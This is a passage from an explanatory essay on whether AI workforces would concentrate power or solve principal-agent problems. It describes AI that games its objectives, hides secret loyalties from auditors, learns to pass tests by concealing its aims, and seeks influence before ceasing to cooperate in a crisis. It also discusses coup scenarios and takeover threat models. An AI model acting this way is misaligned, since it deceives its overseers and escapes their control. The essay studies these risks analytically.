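| 20% | under 0.001% | 0.6% | 80% |

Officers who each refuse only 5% of the time would almost never stop the sturdier plot, and the general's chance of success would be slightly lower with copies. At a refusal rate of 20%, the officers would almost certainly stop it, but the copies probably wouldn't. So the danger from copying depends on how many refusals it takes to stop a coup and how likely each officer was to refuse.

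Real officers do not decide independently either, because they watch one another. Forethought observes that coups often succeed because their leaders create the impression that they have already won. The true difference between officers and copies is therefore smaller than the gap between 0.6% and 95%.

Uniformity could also work against the general. If a model refused unlawful orders 95% of the time, all 100 copies would refuse together 95% of the time. But a general with private access to the model might be able to rehearse, trying different justifications until one worked. Doing this with a human officer is dangerous, because the officer may report the conversation. If each of 20 attempts on the model had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. A model that usually refuses is therefore much weaker protection if nobody else can see what its commander asks it.

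### Whether AI could take their place

AI has already replaced many people in some military desk work. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* describes the Pentagon's Maven system, which combines satellite images, drone feeds and other data to suggest targets. A handful of operators can now do work that took thousands of people two decades ago. An official told *Wired* that the system had raised output from fewer than 100 targets a day to more than 5,000 during the 2026 war with Iran. But Maven is not fully autonomous, and a commander using it would still need soldiers to surround a parliament.

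Some governments want to go much further. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky reports in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that Russia's digital development minister thought AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither government has yet shown that it can do without the officials.

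Gunitsky doubts that rulers would escape their dependence on people, because engineers would have to build, maintain and retrain the AI systems, and the ruler cannot judge their work. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to choose emperors. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could keep the ruler unaware of the threat by delaying an alert for a few hours. Russia already treats its technical workers as hard to replace. When many began to leave in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

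This is a serious difficulty for a ruler who automates with today's technology, but it only partly restores the old check. If the ruler needed ten engineers instead of a hundred officers, and each had the same 5% chance of refusing, the chance that none refused would rise from 0.6% to 60%. A small group is also easier to watch and to pay well. But losing one engineer could do more damage than losing one officer. Gunitsky also limits the argument to the foreseeable future. The systems in Forethought's argument could also do the engineers' work, and the ruler's safety would then depend on the AI's loyalty.

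Most governments cannot build the strongest AI and would have to rent it from abroad, which risks losing access. Gunitsky cites a US export-control order from June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose police depended on such a model would have needed Washington to restore access. Forethought's argument therefore applies most directly to the few countries that develop leading systems themselves.

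People who stand to lose their positions may also resist while they still can. Gunitsky writes that a Chinese monitoring system flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, and that local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Forethought's account partly avoids this problem, because the leader need not mention a coup when proposing automation. Militaries would automate to keep up with rivals, and civilian departments to save money. Someone could misuse the automated systems years later. That seems plausible for clerks and analysts, but army officers have more reason to ask who would command their replacements. However, a plotter who needs only a few battalions can leave most of the army as it is.

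### Open and secret loyalties

Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default. The public, courts and legislatures would press for systems that follow the law, especially in the military. But it worries that this pressure might fail, because leaders have the authority to ask for obedient systems and ordinary reasons for wanting them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody clearly settles which takes priority, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

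It is hard to decide when a military robot should put the law above its commander's orders. In a constitutional crisis, courts and presidents may disagree about what the law requires, and a robot may not have enough information to judge. Existing military AI leaves such judgments to human operators. To prevent a coup, an autonomous system would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was legal. Many people would hesitate to give a machine that discretion, particularly if they fear that AI will escape human control. This reluctance seems the strongest reason to expect singular loyalty, since it would apply even if nobody were plotting a coup when the army bought the robots.

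A secret loyalty would require deliberate sabotage. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the most likely culprit. The executive would first replace human developers with AI systems that follow instructions, then have them build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would do the same to their successors, and the company would eventually sell one of them to the army. An inspection at purchase may come too late, because the compromised systems would have had ample opportunity to prepare for it.

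Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. But in 2025 Forethought considered it very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the work took many steps and the deception was easy to discover. Forethought's argument depends on AI taking over the research, leaving few humans who could notice.

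Even then, the sabotage would have to escape detection in every generation. If auditors had an independent 20% chance of discovering it each time, it would get through five generations only 33% of the time. But if the auditors lacked the tools to recognise it at all, as they might if the company's AI was far ahead of their own, more inspections would not help.

### Sole access to the strongest systems

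If everyone had equally capable AI, a small group would find it hard to seize power, because others could use their own systems to resist. Forethought gives several reasons to expect unequal access. Rising costs may leave few developers, and a government may merge those that remain into one project for security. Company executives may keep dangerous capabilities from the public and from most staff, while AI takes over the jobs of researchers who now need access. This could leave only a few executives or officials with full access.

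In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) explains how a small lead could become decisive. The leading American developers have stayed within a few months of one another. In an "intelligence explosion", AI would speed up research on AI, and the resulting systems would speed it up further. A gap of a few months could then contain far more progress. If research ran ten times as fast, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

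Cotra describes two ways a company could turn this into power over a state. It could sell its AI to the police and the army, which might have no other defence against equally advanced AI. If the systems were loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

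Both possibilities depend on the speed of the intelligence explosion, as Cotra acknowledges. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the explosion might stop early or never happen, in which case laggards could catch up, and that commercial competition could give ordinary customers ever better models. Secret weapons seem harder to produce than loyal software, because somebody has to build the factories, obtain materials and test the results. Forethought answers that a company with a huge civilian robot industry could convert it to military use once challenged. The early stages would at least be visible, although the government might mistake the company for just a successful manufacturer.

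The three risk factors also make one another worse. An executive with an openly obedient AI workforce can use it to build secret loyalties into later models, and sole access to the best research systems helps the executive hide those loyalties from auditors. A head of state with a superior AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. Secret loyalties also make access more unequal, because a model can do its best work for the person it secretly serves and deliberately perform worse for everyone else. A government that has one of these risk factors is much more likely to face the others, so it would be a mistake to estimate the chance of each separately and multiply them.

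### How likely it is, and who would do it

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates how likely the different routes to concentrated power are. The author puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, which is what nonplus means by solving alignment.

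Presidents, prime ministers and dictators feature in most of the 23%. In the likeliest route or two, either an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or a democracy's elected leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

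These numbers combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, though more detailed ones, and the ranges are wide. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because the author gives reasons for it that others can check.

The overall risk also depends on whether the two conditions hold. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and that alignment then has a 50% chance of being solved. The 23% would contribute 0.8 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 9%, to the overall risk. A coup could still happen if alignment failed, since the plotters might not realise that their AI had aims of its own. But Forethought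 expects that the AI systems would then eventually take power from the plotters.

Cotra and nonplus differ mostly in emphasis. Cotra argues that a company could overpower a state if its lead grew large enough, and nonplus thinks the state would usually act first. A reader called Linch made a similar point in reply to Cotra, suggesting that the government would be more likely to nationalise AI companies in whole or part and gain control over their systems' goals. That would stop the company but concentrate power in the executive branch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the matter, raised the same concern when CBS asked about giving the technology to the government. He said a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reproduces the exchange.

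### Whether anyone would intervene in time

The export-control order of June 2026 supports nonplus's view of companies. A government department made a leading developer withdraw its best models, and no AI system helped the company resist. This was an easy case, though, because the government knew which models it wanted to restrict and the company was not trying to hide them.

Routine supervision is much weaker. Also in June, President Trump signed an order that set up a framework for evaluating leading models and giving the government early access to them, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes that it was voluntary. On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public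 authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Three days before the signing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of two federal bodies in the middle of the year. A government that learns of such events months later could also miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

Companies can also gain influence over the government that is supposed to restrain them. Gautam Mukunda gives the example of the British East India Company in a Bloomberg column, which Investor.bg's *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата* summarises. The company collected taxes in India and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, which swore loyalty to the company. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its shares or took its money. Britain nationalised the company only after the Indian rebellion of 1857, when the company had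 ruled much of India for about a century, and this did not benefit the people it had plundered.

Rivals might notice sooner, since they understand the technology, and they have good reason to object if one developer pulls ahead. 80,000 Hours argues that even most of the powerful would lose from extreme concentration, so a large coalition should oppose it. But rivalry also pushes companies and armies to deploy systems before they have tested them properly. Cotra adds that a closer race leaves developers less time to make their AI safe.

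A head of government is harder to stop than a company, because courts, legislatures and officials would have to act against someone who already commands the army, and automation might be replacing some of those officials. States' ability to restrain companies is therefore no reassurance about the routes that nonplus considers most likely. In those cases, the outcome depends on the safeguards that determine who else has a say over the state's AI.

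### Losing power without a coup

Power could also become concentrated even if elections and parliaments continued. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar imagines a United States in which party insiders choose candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever promises the best handouts. A few very rich people decide foreign policy and what to invest in. People go along with it because they are getting richer, and may not realise how little effect their votes have.

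In this scenario, nobody has to violate a constitution. Ball describes such cases with a phrase from James Madison, who helped write the US constitution and doubted that "parchment barriers" could hold back people who wanted power. A right to vote or to sue has mattered partly because governments also needed the voters' work and taxes. Some existing AI systems already have similarly weak checks. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study of six systems for surveillance, predictive policing and manipulating information, in both democracies and autocracies. Among other features, the researchers looked for "symbolic safeguards", meaning accountability procedures without genuine enforcement. They chose systems that already worried them, so the study cannot show how common the problem is.

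*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control even without a small ruling group, through many separate decisions that each seemed sensible to the person who made it. Economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well, the paper argues, partly because they needed people to function. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions that keep serving people will bear costs that their competitors avoid. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that does not, and a state that protects human jobs may fall behind its neighbours. Each loss of influence makes the next more likely, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change the laws that still protect those workers.

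On power concentration, the main difference from Forethought's argument is that there may be no principal in control at the end. Owners and presidents might remain formally in charge but feel unable to overrule their AI systems without losing to competitors who defer to theirs. Safeguards against secret loyalty or illegal orders would do little to prevent this, since the systems could be following lawful instructions throughout.

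People whose work nobody needs seem able to obtain more through law and politics than the argument implies. Retired people produce little for the market, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, largely because they vote. The comparison is imperfect because the state still needs the cooperation of workers and soldiers, who expect to grow old themselves. If AI took over their work, pensions would depend on laws that the government no longer had any economic reason to keep. States that live on oil or minerals instead of taxes offer some evidence of how far such a government might neglect its people. Much may also depend on timing, because citizens have more power to secure a share of AI's wealth, and a say over its use, while governments still need their labour.

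## The view that the principal-agent problem would persist in new forms

A chief executive or a would-be dictator gains from an AI workforce only if it pursues the aims they give it. Some economists and AI researchers doubt that it would do so reliably. They expect AI to remove some causes of the principal-agent problem, such as idleness, but to introduce new ones.

### Training goals as incomplete contracts

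The parallel that Hadfield and Koh draw between training goals and incomplete contracts goes back to a 2019 paper by Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Employment contracts also have many gaps, but people seldom exploit them all. A caterer whose contract mentions only the price and the number of meals still knows not to serve spoiled food. A court would read that duty into the contract, other customers would hear about the food, and most caterers share the customer's idea of a decent meal. Hadfield and Koh observe that people fill such gaps with shared norms, and ask how developers could build AI agents that do the same. An AI agent follows these norms only as far as its training has led it to.

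*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" that closes customers' support requests without solving their problems. The agent need not dislike work to do this. A bonus might not help, because a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out. The agency rent may therefore disappear while another part of agency cost, the loss from work that misses the aim, grows.

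LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, contrasts AI systems with human employees, who bring their own values to a job. An AI system's objectives come from its designers, so conflicts of aims arise from gaps and mistakes in what the designers specify.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In its model, resources are limited, the principal cares about several features of the world, and the agent's reward covers only some of them. The paper derives the conditions under which optimising such a reward indefinitely makes the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low. As an invented example, suppose a support desk divides 100 hours of computing time between closing requests quickly and solving customers' problems. The desk's value to the owner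 is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, but the reward counts only speed. An agent that maximises the reward will spend all 100 hours on closing requests quickly, which makes the desk's value to the owner zero.

| Hours on speed | Hours on solving problems | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

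If the desk starts at ten hours on speed, the reward helps the owner at first but does harm past the halfway point, even though the agent's score keeps rising. A weak system might stall somewhere in the middle, so a goal that worked well for years can fail when the owner installs a more capable system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that principals can do better if they can update the reward over time. An owner could add a penalty for repeat requests when complaints rise at 60 hours, but only if they notice the problem and can still change the goal.

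Markets may limit the damage. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents value both the firm's profit and a score for some unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work it was meant to measure. An agent diverts computing capacity to the task until the score from one more unit is worth only as much as the expected profit it gives up:

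$$m\pi = \frac{\psi}{b_0 + b}$$

Here *b* is the diverted capacity, π is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and *m* is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide loss. The constants ψ and *b*₀ describe how attractive the score is. If ψ is 20, *b*₀ is 10, π is 1 and there is no risk (*m* = 1), each agent diverts 10 units.

Widespread diversion has two opposing effects. When AI agents everywhere do less useful work, firms want fewer employees, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. If this raises π to 1.2, diversion falls to about 6.7. But diversion also raises the risk of the economy-wide loss, which Pinter assumes would not affect the agents' scores. If *m* falls to 0.5, diversion rises to 30. The same economy could also settle at either of two levels of diversion. For example, 10 and 30 units per firm would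 both sustain themselves if π stayed at 1 and the chance of losing everything were almost zero at 10 units and 50% at 30.

Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied a single state with little diversion. The estimates are guesses, so they are weak evidence that markets will keep the problem small.

### The dispute between Christiano and Hanson

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that many such failures could add up to a loss of human control. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A campaign can test thousands of messages to see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot use the same method to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

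Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Police forces would reduce complaints partly by suppressing them, and advisers would manipulate investors into thinking their money had made a difference. For a while, people could fix each measure as it failed. Eventually the system would become too complex for human reasoning, and other automated systems would take over correcting it while pursuing easily measured goals of their own.

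The second half of the scenario concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence for any reason would perform well, because performing well would help it gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. They would make themselves useful and appear harmless until a war or another crisis, when many could stop cooperating at once and people would be unable to recover. People could also lose control without noticing, until military leaders gave an order and the automated forces ignored it.

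Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post on agency failure that Christiano's scenario does not fit what economists know about agents. He wrote that it is plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI does ten times as much, the principal may lose ten times as much to agency problems but still comes out far ahead. Christiano's scenario seemed to require losses so much larger that people would end up worse off than before.

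Hanson added that principal-agent research has not shown smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents those agents earn are modest. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers to run a kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ones. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different bears the burden of argument.

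Edward V is an awkward case for this example. He became king of England at twelve in 1483, and within three months his protector had taken the throne as Richard III. The case shows how much an agent can take when nobody can enforce the terms of the job. It does not show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, because ministers and generals have deposed plenty of adult rulers too.

### How far agency theory applies to AI

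In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson reviewed the dispute and consulted several economists. They concluded that the literature is consistent with Christiano's scenario but provides little evidence about how likely it is.

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether the scenario implied unusually high agency rents. He did not think so, because ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively richer and more influential, leaving people to share the world with a powerful rival. Suppose human wealth grows from 100 to 400 while AI systems accumulate 600. People would be four times as rich but control only 40% of total wealth, which could be disastrous in a conflict. Agency theory can estimate the rent, but it does not cover what the agent later does with it. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who spends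 her earnings on a gun and shoots the principal.

It is uncertain whether AI systems could accumulate many resources. They probably won't receive wages, although they might obtain computing power for their own purposes. A system that is switched off after each task has little chance to save anything. Competition could also reduce rents if a principal can choose between several agents. But an auction among copies of one model would help little, since they would all have the same aims and make the same bid.

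The literature is even less informative about AI that does something its designers never imagined, because most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson take an example from a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a machine to reverse ocean acidification and it develops a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a model of such a case would be easy to write. Its conclusion would follow immediately from the assumption that the principal had overlooked the harmful option. That may be why economists have paid such cases little attention, so the lack of research is not evidence that such accidents are unlikely.

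Other assumptions fit AI badly too. An extensive search by Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The results are also fragile, so a finding about one kind of job may not apply to another. Most models also assume that courts can enforce the contract, an assumption that was central to AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's earlier objection to Hanson. Carlier and Davidson thought this mattered less, because people would promptly stop using AI if they could not enforce their contracts with it. That seems too optimistic. People might well continue while the losses were small compared with the benefits, and find out too late that they could not stop.

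Hanson answered that real principals overlook things all the time, so there should already be room for models that include this. He added that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions. This is a fair defence of agency theory as a tool, but it does not support the original argument, which relied on what existing models had found.

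Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers the case in which nobody can enforce anything. Even a superintelligence that cared nothing for people might not take everything they produce if they could flee to a rival system, if it expected to live off their output for a long time, or if they could refuse to produce more than they needed unless it paid them in advance. To illustrate the second condition, suppose people produce 100 a year as long as the AI takes no more than 40, and produce nothing once it has taken everything. Taking 40 every year is then worth more to the AI than taking 100 once if it values next year's income at more than 60% of this year's.

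The argument is weak because it assumes that the AI needs people to produce things. If copies of the AI could make 150 a year with the same land and machines, even a very patient AI would have no economic reason to leave the land and machines under human control. Carlier and Davidson raised a similar doubt about whether repeated dealings would keep a powerful AI cooperative.

### Owners and AI managers

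Patel claims that an all-AI company would have no principal-agent problem, but concedes in a footnote to *What fully automated firms will look like* that there would be an "intensified" problem between the AI managers, who would suddenly know everything, and outside shareholders, who would know roughly nothing.

Shareholders know little about their companies today, but chief executives don't know everything either. Knowledge is scattered among thousands of employees, some of whom talk to auditors, journalists or rival firms. The AI chief executive Patel describes would absorb every customer conversation and engineering decision, and no human employee would be left to contradict it. If it blamed bad luck for the failure of a ten-year project, the owners would find it very hard to check.

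Owners could still judge the company by its profits, and those who want only money may be satisfied with that. But profit over a few years is the sort of measurable goal that worries Christiano, since managers can raise it by neglecting investments that pay off later. Owners could also hire AI auditors. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other AI agents, which can act too fast or in ways too complex for humans to follow. The auditor would need to be a different system from the manager, because a copy would probably share its aims and blind spots.

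### Officials and the systems that draft for them

The same gap can open within a single decision when an official signs what a machine has written. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares this with government in Ming China. In 1380 the Hongwu emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all executive power himself. One man could not deal with all the reports from the provinces, so a body of secretaries began to read them and attach a proposed reply to each. The emperor could approve the draft or write his own reply, but approving was so much easier that, in Niu's account, the draft effectively became the decision.

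The arithmetic is similar for a modern official. Suppose 200 AI drafts arrive each day, and each takes two minutes to read and sign but an hour to redo from the original documents. Signing them all takes six hours and forty minutes, which leaves time in an eight-hour day to redo one as a check. If one draft in a hundred is slanted, the official will find a slanted one about every hundred working days, after signing about 200 other slanted drafts.

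Overriding the system is also risky for the official. Niu points out that an official who rejects its advice and turns out to be wrong takes all the blame, while one who accepts it can appeal to its good record. Accepting the advice may also lead to more accurate decisions. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which a decision passes through several people or systems, each of which may correct errors or introduce new ones. In this model, the person or system with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last.

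Suppose that 20% of cases start out wrong. The AI corrects 80% of errors and spoils 2% of correct decisions, while the official corrects 30% and spoils 5%. If the AI reviews each case first and the official has the final say, 8.6% of decisions end up wrong. If the order is reversed, 5.2% do, and if the AI reviews cases alone, 5.6% do. A department that cared about its error rate would have good reason to make the official's signature a formality. But this calculation holds only if everyone agrees on what counts as an error, and a draft that served someone else's aims might never be counted as one.

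The comparison with the Ming court is imperfect, because secretaries had careers and allies to think of, while a drafting system may have no aim beyond producing drafts that people approve. Even that aim could cause problems, since the easiest draft to approve is often one that confirms what the official already believes. Niu argues that training on human ratings encourages systems to write such drafts. A ruler who relies on a system like this might hear less bad news than one who relies on frightened subordinates.

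Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state is more capable and more digitised. Niu thinks efficient administrations may be handling failures internally, so the public never hears of them. These states may also have fewer failures, and counts of public incidents cannot separate the two explanations.

### Several principals with different aims

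Even a perfectly obedient AI agent would have to choose between its developer, the business that deploys it, its user and the law whenever they required different things. LaCroix adds people whom the system affects but does not serve, such as residents of districts where the police rely on its predictions. LaCroix argues that a system can work transparently and exactly as specified and still be misaligned with anyone whose goals the specification left out.

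An order of precedence is one way to handle such conflicts. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a specification under which a model obeys the platform first, then the application's developer, then the user, who may never see the platform's or developer's instructions. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for running shoes under $100, and a hidden instruction tells it to favour sellers who pay the platform a commission. The agent buys a pair for $95 when an equally good pair costs $80. It has done what the platform intended and stayed within the user's limit, but the user has unknowingly paid $15 more than necessary. A human agent who did this could be in breach of the duty of loyalty in agency law.

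An order of precedence cannot settle conflicts between principals who are equals, such as two department heads who share an assistant. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such an agent needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts, and that without one it may favour whoever makes demands most assertively. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) considers a similar weakness in agents that negotiate bills or make sales calls for someone else. The person on the other end can flatter or pressure them into concessions their principal never authorised, and the usual model of an agent assumes that it serves whoever is talking to it.

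Complete obedience to one person would settle these conflicts but leave everyone else unprotected. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a "corrigible" agent, which accepts correction from legitimate principals, from a "submissive" one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. According to the paper, designing agents that defer to legitimate authority but resist misuse is an unsolved problem. Part of the difficulty is political, because someone has to decide whose authority is legitimate.

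### What training and inspection could change

People who expect AI to solve the principal-agent problem can reply that developers can change an AI system's aims through training, whereas employers can only reward or punish behaviour. As with Shulman's emulations, developers can also test the system in staged situations and inspect it directly, so they could see much of what human agents can hide.

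*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even if principals could observe a model's internal states, they might not be able to infer its intentions, just as an employer who could watch every neuron in a worker's brain might learn little about the worker's loyalty. Monitoring also costs money, so some gap between what the principal and the agent know is likely to remain.

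Tests can also backfire if developers train against them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate systems secretly seek influence, and that a test catches 90 of them and passes all the honest ones. If the developer discards the 90, only 10 of the remaining 910 systems are dangerous, or 1.1%. If the developer instead retrains the 90 until they pass, half might lose their hidden aims while the other half learn to hide them better. Then 55 of the 1,000 are dangerous, or 5.5%, and the test no longer detects any of them. Christiano warns that rewarding systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for a system that wants influence. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping some tests out of training, as long as the AI cannot tell these tests from real work.

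A company run by copies of one AI system has reason to spend far more on checking that system than on checking any one human manager, because the copies share the same flaws. If each of 10,000 human managers has a 1% chance of being an embezzler, the company can expect about 100 embezzlers and budget for the losses. If its 10,000 managers are copies of one AI system with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, it will probably have no trouble, but there is a 1% chance that every manager fails in the same way, perhaps on the same day. The expected number of bad managers is the same, but few companies could survive the second case. However, a developer who finds the flaw in time can correct every copy.

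The company that uses the AI may not have these tools. A bank that rents its AI managers can test them, but it may need the developer's help to examine their internal workings or change their aims. Hadfield and Koh note that customers can adjust some commercial models, and can download and modify "open-weight" ones. That gives the bank more control if it has experts who know how to make such changes. Otherwise, it has to trust the developer much as it used to trust its managers.

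## The view that AI would spread power by making it cheaper to cooperate

Tenants, small businesses and voters could use AI agents too, not just chief executives and rulers. Large organisations are powerful partly because everyone else struggles to find one another, reach agreements and monitor the people who act for them. If AI made this much easier, people could do without some of those organisations and deal with the rest on more equal terms.

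### Markets in place of hierarchies

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents may greatly reduce the cost of using markets by taking over tasks such as comparing prices and checking that the other side keeps to the deal. By Coase's reasoning, a company could then buy many things it now makes itself, unless AI reduced the cost of organising work inside the company even more. Data on firm size would be needed to tell which effect is larger.

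Small buyers have the most to gain, because many of these costs are the same for a small order as for a large one. Suppose finding and checking a supplier takes $2,000 of staff time. That adds 20% to the cost of a $10,000 order but only 0.2% to a $1 million order. If an AI agent does the job for $20, the added cost falls to 0.2% for the small order and 0.002% for the large one, and the large buyer's advantage almost disappears.

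AI agents could also make up for inexperience. Most people buy a home about once a decade, and they negotiate with sellers' agents who handle sales every day. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an AI agent drawing on millions of past transactions could give any buyer the bargaining skill of a frequent trader. It could also spend longer negotiating than a person would, for example by starting on a summer rental eighteen months ahead and holding many such negotiations at once.

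Some of these gains may cancel out. If every jobseeker's agent sends out hundreds of tailored applications, employers have more to read and learn less from each one. Sellers may respond to better shoppers by making prices more confusing. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but Shahidi and colleagues note that this largely failed to happen. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner on people's behalf. In this model, when a match depends on enough characteristics, small errors in the clones make their search less effective than meeting just two candidates in person.

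### Bargaining over harms now left to the state

In 1960 Coase applied similar reasoning to pollution and other harms to third parties. If bargaining were free and the law made clear who had which rights, the polluter and the neighbours could agree on a deal that left both better off than a ban or unlimited pollution would. Economists call this the Coase theorem. Bargaining among thousands of people takes a lot of time and money, so governments regulate instead.

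In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines AI agents doing this bargaining. The agent of a resident whose child has asthma asks a high price for letting diesel lorries use the street, and a lorry's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour goes into labour, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the road. No official has to know about the asthma or the labour. This answers Hayek's objection to central planning because the knowledge stays with the people who have it.

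Krier keeps a role for the state. Courts would have to enforce the agreements, and the state would have to stop anyone planning to release a pathogen, since that is not a harm to bargain over. For decisions about a community's character, Krier would give everyone an equal vote instead of letting the highest bidder win.

Little of this exists yet. Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme for the British agency ARIA on agents that mobilise, negotiate and verify on people's behalf. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a trial in which people at a temporary village get personal agents to arrange dinners and negotiate community decisions. People who choose to attend such a village can probably reach agreement more easily than a factory and its neighbours.

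### Ten thousand residents and one firm

Krier claims that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and so solve the collective action problem. An example shows which part of the problem they would solve. A firm plans a project that is worth 100,000 to it but would do 20 worth of harm to each of 10,000 residents through noise and dirty air. The total harm, 200,000, exceeds the project's benefit. The firm has a legal right to go ahead, but would drop the project for 110,000. An organiser offers to collect 12 from each resident, pay the firm and keep the remaining 10,000.

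To take part, residents also have to spend time learning about the project, attending meetings and checking the contract. If that time is worth 25 to each of them, nobody acts, since the harm is only 20. If agents reduce that figure to 1, each resident can spend 13 in total to avoid a harm of 20, a gain of 7.

But each resident would still prefer that the others pay. If everyone else contributes, a resident who stays out avoids the harm without paying and gains 20 instead of 7. If too few others contribute, a resident who pays loses 13. Staying out is better in both cases, and making the agents even cheaper would not change that.

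Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates the fear of wasting a contribution from the temptation to ride free on other people's. Tabarrok's example is a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A conditional pledge, which takes people's money only if enough others sign, addresses the fear of waste. If the pledge takes effect only when everyone signs, it also addresses free riding, because nobody can stay out and still benefit. For this example, the table shows what one resident gains or loses compared with letting the project go ahead.

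| Terms | Sign, and everyone else signs | Refuse, and everyone else signs | Sign, but too few others do | Refuse, and too few others sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment without conditions | 7 | 20 | −13 | 0 |
| Pledge that needs 9,500 signatures | 7 | 20 | −1 | 0 |
| Pledge that needs all 10,000 | 7 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The same, with a bonus of 3 if it fails | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under the third set of terms, a resident who expects everyone else to sign should sign. But a resident who expects someone else to refuse saves 1 by not signing, so residents who expect the pledge to fail can cause it to fail. Tabarrok's solution, in the last row, is for the organiser to promise that if the pledge fails, everyone who signed will get a bonus. Signing is then the better choice whatever the others do.

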